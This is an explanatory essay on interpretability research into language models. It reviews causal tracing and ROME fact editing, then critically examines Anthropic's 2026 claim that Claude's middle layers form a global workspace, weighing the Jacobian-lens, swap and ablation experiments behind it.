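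Part of this order comes from the patching method. Curth and colleagues explain that if two prompts differ in a single token, patching either that token's vector before the first layer or the final position's vector after the last layer restores the answer completely. Any network that uses the token will therefore seem to hold the information early at one position and late at another. The informative results are the depth at which the information moves and whether MLPs or attention heads contribute most along the way.

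Meng and colleagues then tested the location with an editing method, ROME. It treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. To make the model name England instead of France, ROME finds the key k* for Macron and a value v* that leads to "England", then adds a matrix Δ such that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*. The simplest such matrix is

Δ = (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ k*)

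Suppose k* is (1, 0), W currently returns (2, 0) for it, and the new value should be (0, 3). Δ adds (−2, 3) whenever the layer receives k*, but adds nothing for the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to k*. ROME uses a refined version of this update that also accounts for the keys the layer usually receives, to limit damage to other facts.

Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts, and affected other subjects least, when they were made at the subject's last token in the middle layers. This agreed with the tracing results, so Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

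*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with editing fact by fact and found that tracing did not indicate which layer to edit. The two methods can agree on average even when they disagree on individual facts. Suppose one fact traces to layer 10 and another to layer 24, but editing works best at layer 17 for both. The averages would match, although tracing had identified the wrong layer to edit each time.

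Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing test different things. This makes sense in a transformer, because each layer's input is the sum of everything added before it, so an edit at one layer can override what another layer normally contributes. A successful edit shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the original answer came from that layer.

They still see some value in tracing, because it helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. But if the two methods are used to answer different questions, an edit's success or failure can neither confirm nor refute a traced location. The result therefore removes one of the main reasons to believe that facts are stored in the middle layers, but it does not prove the claim false.

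Researchers who develop editing methods still use tracing as a guide. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), for example, applied it to a two-layer toy model, found a larger effect in the first MLP and edited that one. Other work has raised doubts about both the tracing and the edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many facts do not produce the expected tracing pattern.

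It also tested whether ROME changes a fact stored in the model or only how the model completes certain phrases. If a model has learned from an edit that Canada's capital is Rome instead of Ottawa, it should also apply that fact when the statement is reversed. Likewise, an edit to the treatment for a toothache should carry over to a synonym for "toothache". ROME did much worse on these tests than on the wording it had edited, and the paper concludes that ROME changes only the association between particular tokens. The middle layers may therefore be a good place to change how a model finishes a sentence without being the stage where it recalls facts.

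## The global workspace claim about Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic propose a more general role for the middle layers. They argue that Claude holds a small set of representations there that many parts of the network can use, much as the influential global workspace theory says of the human brain. They took the theory's diagram and looked for its parts in a network, which is what the boxology warning is about.

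### The workspace diagram

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain what makes some information conscious. Researchers can test the theory's claims about how a system is organised without settling that question, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

The diagram shows specialised processors, such as those for vision or movement, around a small hub. The processors work in parallel and mostly in isolation. The hub sends the information it receives to all of them, so any of them can use it. The hub has limited room, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

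The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory for the brain, in which neurons with long connections form the hub. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe ignition, a sign that information has entered the workspace. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness sets off either sustained activity across much of the brain or activity that quickly dies away, with little in between.

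The diagram therefore combines four claims that each need their own evidence: there is a shared format, the processors are isolated, the hub has limited capacity, and contents compete for it. A transformer already has a shared hub by design, the residual stream. To establish more than this, researchers have to show that the network uses some of the stream's contents much more widely than others.

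### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put consciously accessible information into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream vector at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives the change in each number of the final vector for a tiny change in each number of the earlier one. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying J_ℓ by the network's output matrix W_U gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, called its J-lens vector. To read an activation, the researchers rank the tokens by

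lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the same formula without J_ℓ.

Because the lens averages a direction's effects over contexts, it can miss a direction whose effects are large but cancel out. Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every context, and another raises it by 6 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 6 in the rest. Their average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens finds only the first.

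There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the stream, so combinations of them could produce almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. This means it is not a subspace like the ones Saha and colleagues looked for. For any other activation, the researchers call the nearest such sum the J-space component and what is left over the remainder. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

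To test causation, the researchers swapped the amounts of two word vectors in an activation. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors doesn't change. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found readable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through its layers.

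### Report and reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties that the theory attributes to the contents of the hub. The first is that a system can report those contents. The researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model had chosen soccer, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it answer "rugby".

The researchers acknowledge that this result is hardly surprising, because the lens selects directions that make the model say particular words. They therefore ran a second version with concept vectors found without the lens, by averaging activations on prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and rescaled both to the same size. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance but produced most of the effect.

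The second property is a role in reasoning. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the unstated step "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers then found vectors for the unstated step in 90 questions without using the lens, and split those vectors in the same way.

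| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a separately found vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the remainder worked mostly by changing the J-space at later layers.

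Two results make it less likely that the "spider" vector simply contains some of the answer "8". First, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. Second, when the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout contained 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely as the answer, while replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so later steps must have computed with it.

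However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. In the researchers' attribution graph of this calculation, most of the influence on the output also passed outside the J-space. The J-space carries some intermediate results, but much of the calculation happens elsewhere.

### Control and reuse

The third property is control on request. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the readout. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers.

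The target almost never appeared without an instruction, but this is a poor comparison because the instruction also mentions the target. When the prompt mentioned the target without asking the model to do anything, the target still appeared on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate added only a little. Prompts that described the target as irrelevant are better evidence of control, because they reduced its presence well below the level produced by a mention alone. Telling the model not to think about the target barely reduced it.

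The fourth property, reuse, is the most direct test of broadcasting. If many processes read the same representation, changing it should alter all their results. Swapping "France" for "China" gave the right answers for China on prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none of the 48 about numbers.

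Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words. The experiment is good evidence of a shared format for countries, but not for every kind of content.

### Routine tasks

The fifth property is selectivity, meaning that routine processing does not need the hub. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar for all eight passages.

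The comparison is well designed because all the tasks depend on the same fact and "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in each. But the swap covered only the question, so the model could still continue the passage by relying on the Spanish words themselves, without needing the name of the language.

In another experiment, the model had to continue a text and break its lines at the right width, which requires tracking the length of each line. No numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties, at every position, did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length directly, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

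Swapping the numbers left the line breaks unchanged, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a swap does almost nothing if neither number is active. The more useful finding is that the same information appears in the J-space when a question requires it, but not when the model uses it only to break lines.

### What the ablation removed

In the broadest test, an ablation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent it from saying the answer. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks, 12 of which fell into two groups.

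| Little or no loss | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Two-step questions |
| Judging sentiment | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Summarising |
| | Translating |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same mathematics problems. The ablation did much less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. On ordinary text, the model remained fluent, and its predictions changed much less than its answers to two-step questions.

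Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this as a split between routine abilities, including the recall of simple facts, and higher-order thinking. The table doesn't fit that split neatly, because trivia questions are in the right-hand column even though they mainly test the recall of facts. Gurnee and colleagues describe the impaired tasks more carefully, as requiring recall or free-form generation based on inferred content.

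The columns also differ in a simpler way, because the model chooses from a few options or copies from a passage in every task on the left but has to produce its own answer in every task on the right. The ablation may therefore impair open-ended answering more than flexible reasoning. Researchers could check this by making the two-step questions multiple choice and asking the simple knowledge questions without options.

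Gurnee and colleagues also do not report the converse, an ablation that impairs the tasks on the left and spares those on the right. They have a single dissociation, which could arise if all the tasks drew on one resource and some needed more of it. For example, a weak trace of the right answer might be enough to select it from four options but not to rank it above every other word in the vocabulary.

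The researchers did not match the tasks for difficulty. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 helps a little, because it suggests that the ablation did not just make Sonnet weaker overall. But Haiku was trained separately and was not ablated, so the comparison cannot replace a second ablation in Sonnet.

The size of the intervention varied too, because ten vectors make up more of an activation when they are strongly active. The ablation may therefore have removed more on some tasks than on others. The researchers also ablated random directions as a comparison for two-step questions and ordinary text, but they report no such comparison for the set of 14 tasks. They used size-matched controls in a separate experiment on how the model describes experiences, so such controls were feasible.

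A complete converse test may be impossible, because damage to language processing will also impair reasoning if the hub depends on the processors around it. Researchers could still learn something from a narrower test, such as disabling the mechanism that tracks line length and checking whether the model can still answer two-step questions.

The researchers come closest to a double dissociation when they compare earlier and later layers of the J-space. They gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Removing "France" from the later layers made the model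 worse at naming the country and better at avoiding it.

The late effect is almost inevitable, since removing the signal to say a word makes that word less likely under either instruction. Removing another country's vector by the same amount had a smaller early effect on avoidance, so the model seems to use its early representation of France to avoid saying the word.

Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that a working definition of an automatic task could be one that does not need it. If researchers adopt that definition, the claim that automatic tasks survive the ablation becomes true by definition and no longer tests the theory.

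### How much the lens builds in

One objection to the whole project is that the lens selects directions for their influence on what the model outputs, so it will inevitably find an influential set. This objection is much stronger against the experiments on verbal report than against those on reasoning. The lens selects the "ant" vector for making the model output "ant", which doesn't guarantee that the vector will also make it output "6".

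The objection also applies to some of the evidence for broadcasting. The researchers measured how strongly the next MLP amplifies different directions. In the middle layers, it amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the output directions of individual neurons about as much as random ones. However, J_ℓ is calculated through those same later layers, so it tends to favour directions they amplify. A stricter control would use directions chosen for a strong average effect on later activations, whether or not they made any particular word more likely.

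The researchers also identified attention heads that seemed to copy J-space contents between positions. In one experiment, they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. Disabling these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers caused no drop. The heads are important for such reports, though the researchers had chosen them for how well they carry J-lens vectors.

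The lens cannot show whether a hub would be mainly verbal, because it detects only contents that correspond to single tokens. It can represent "blackmail" only through fragments such as "black". It also lists words without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together with nothing to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they cannot make sense of some readouts. They have begun to extend the method to longer words and phrases.

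### Processors, capacity and competition

The evidence is strongest for the shared format and weakest for the isolated processors, which occupy most of the diagram. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules. They also say that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors. In their method, everything outside the J-space is what remains after they subtract it, and that remainder could contain many isolated processors or one heavily interconnected system.

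Estimates of capacity depend on what researchers count. At a typical position, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present in the readout at any point, and one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few. Several vectors can evidently represent one idea. Dehaene and Naccache had noted that 25 is far more than the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. They consider the later list results closer to what global workspace theory predicts.

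Having few active concepts doesn't by itself establish a bottleneck, since superposition also requires this. In a bottleneck, one concept or result must interfere with another, and the evidence for that is mixed. When the model had to hold two concepts in mind while copying a sentence, they appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem rarely appeared at the same token. The arithmetic answer reached the top of the readout at some point on 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only task, and on 72% when the model also had to hold a concept in mind.

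To look for ignition, the researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From about the start of the J-space's range of layers, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. This test is valuable because its main measurement does not use the Jacobian lens. But activations outside the J-space also switched abruptly, though somewhat later and less sharply. Settling on one reading of an ambiguous word also differs from processors competing for access to a hub.

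Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they have a stake in the theory, and a test they proposed inspired the experiment on naming and avoiding countries. Their commentary also grew out of exchanges with Anthropic while the paper was still changing. They still point out differences between Claude and the brain that matter for the diagram. The brain theory predicts dedicated hub neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else. In the brain, loops of activity sustain the hub's contents, but information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token. The "hub" in Claude is therefore a way of encoding information, not a separate part of the network.

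They also proposed a test that keeps the task the same and varies only the length of the gap the model has to bridge. In Anthropic's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", and the number of words in between varies. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent. This comparison is much closer than one between sonnets and sentiment. Longer gaps may simply be harder, though, so the test would be more convincing if the intact model did equally well at every length.

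Some of the main findings also hold in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but these results come from the same team and the same family of models. Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for models with public weights, so other researchers can run the missing controls on those models. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, or when in training the workspace appears.
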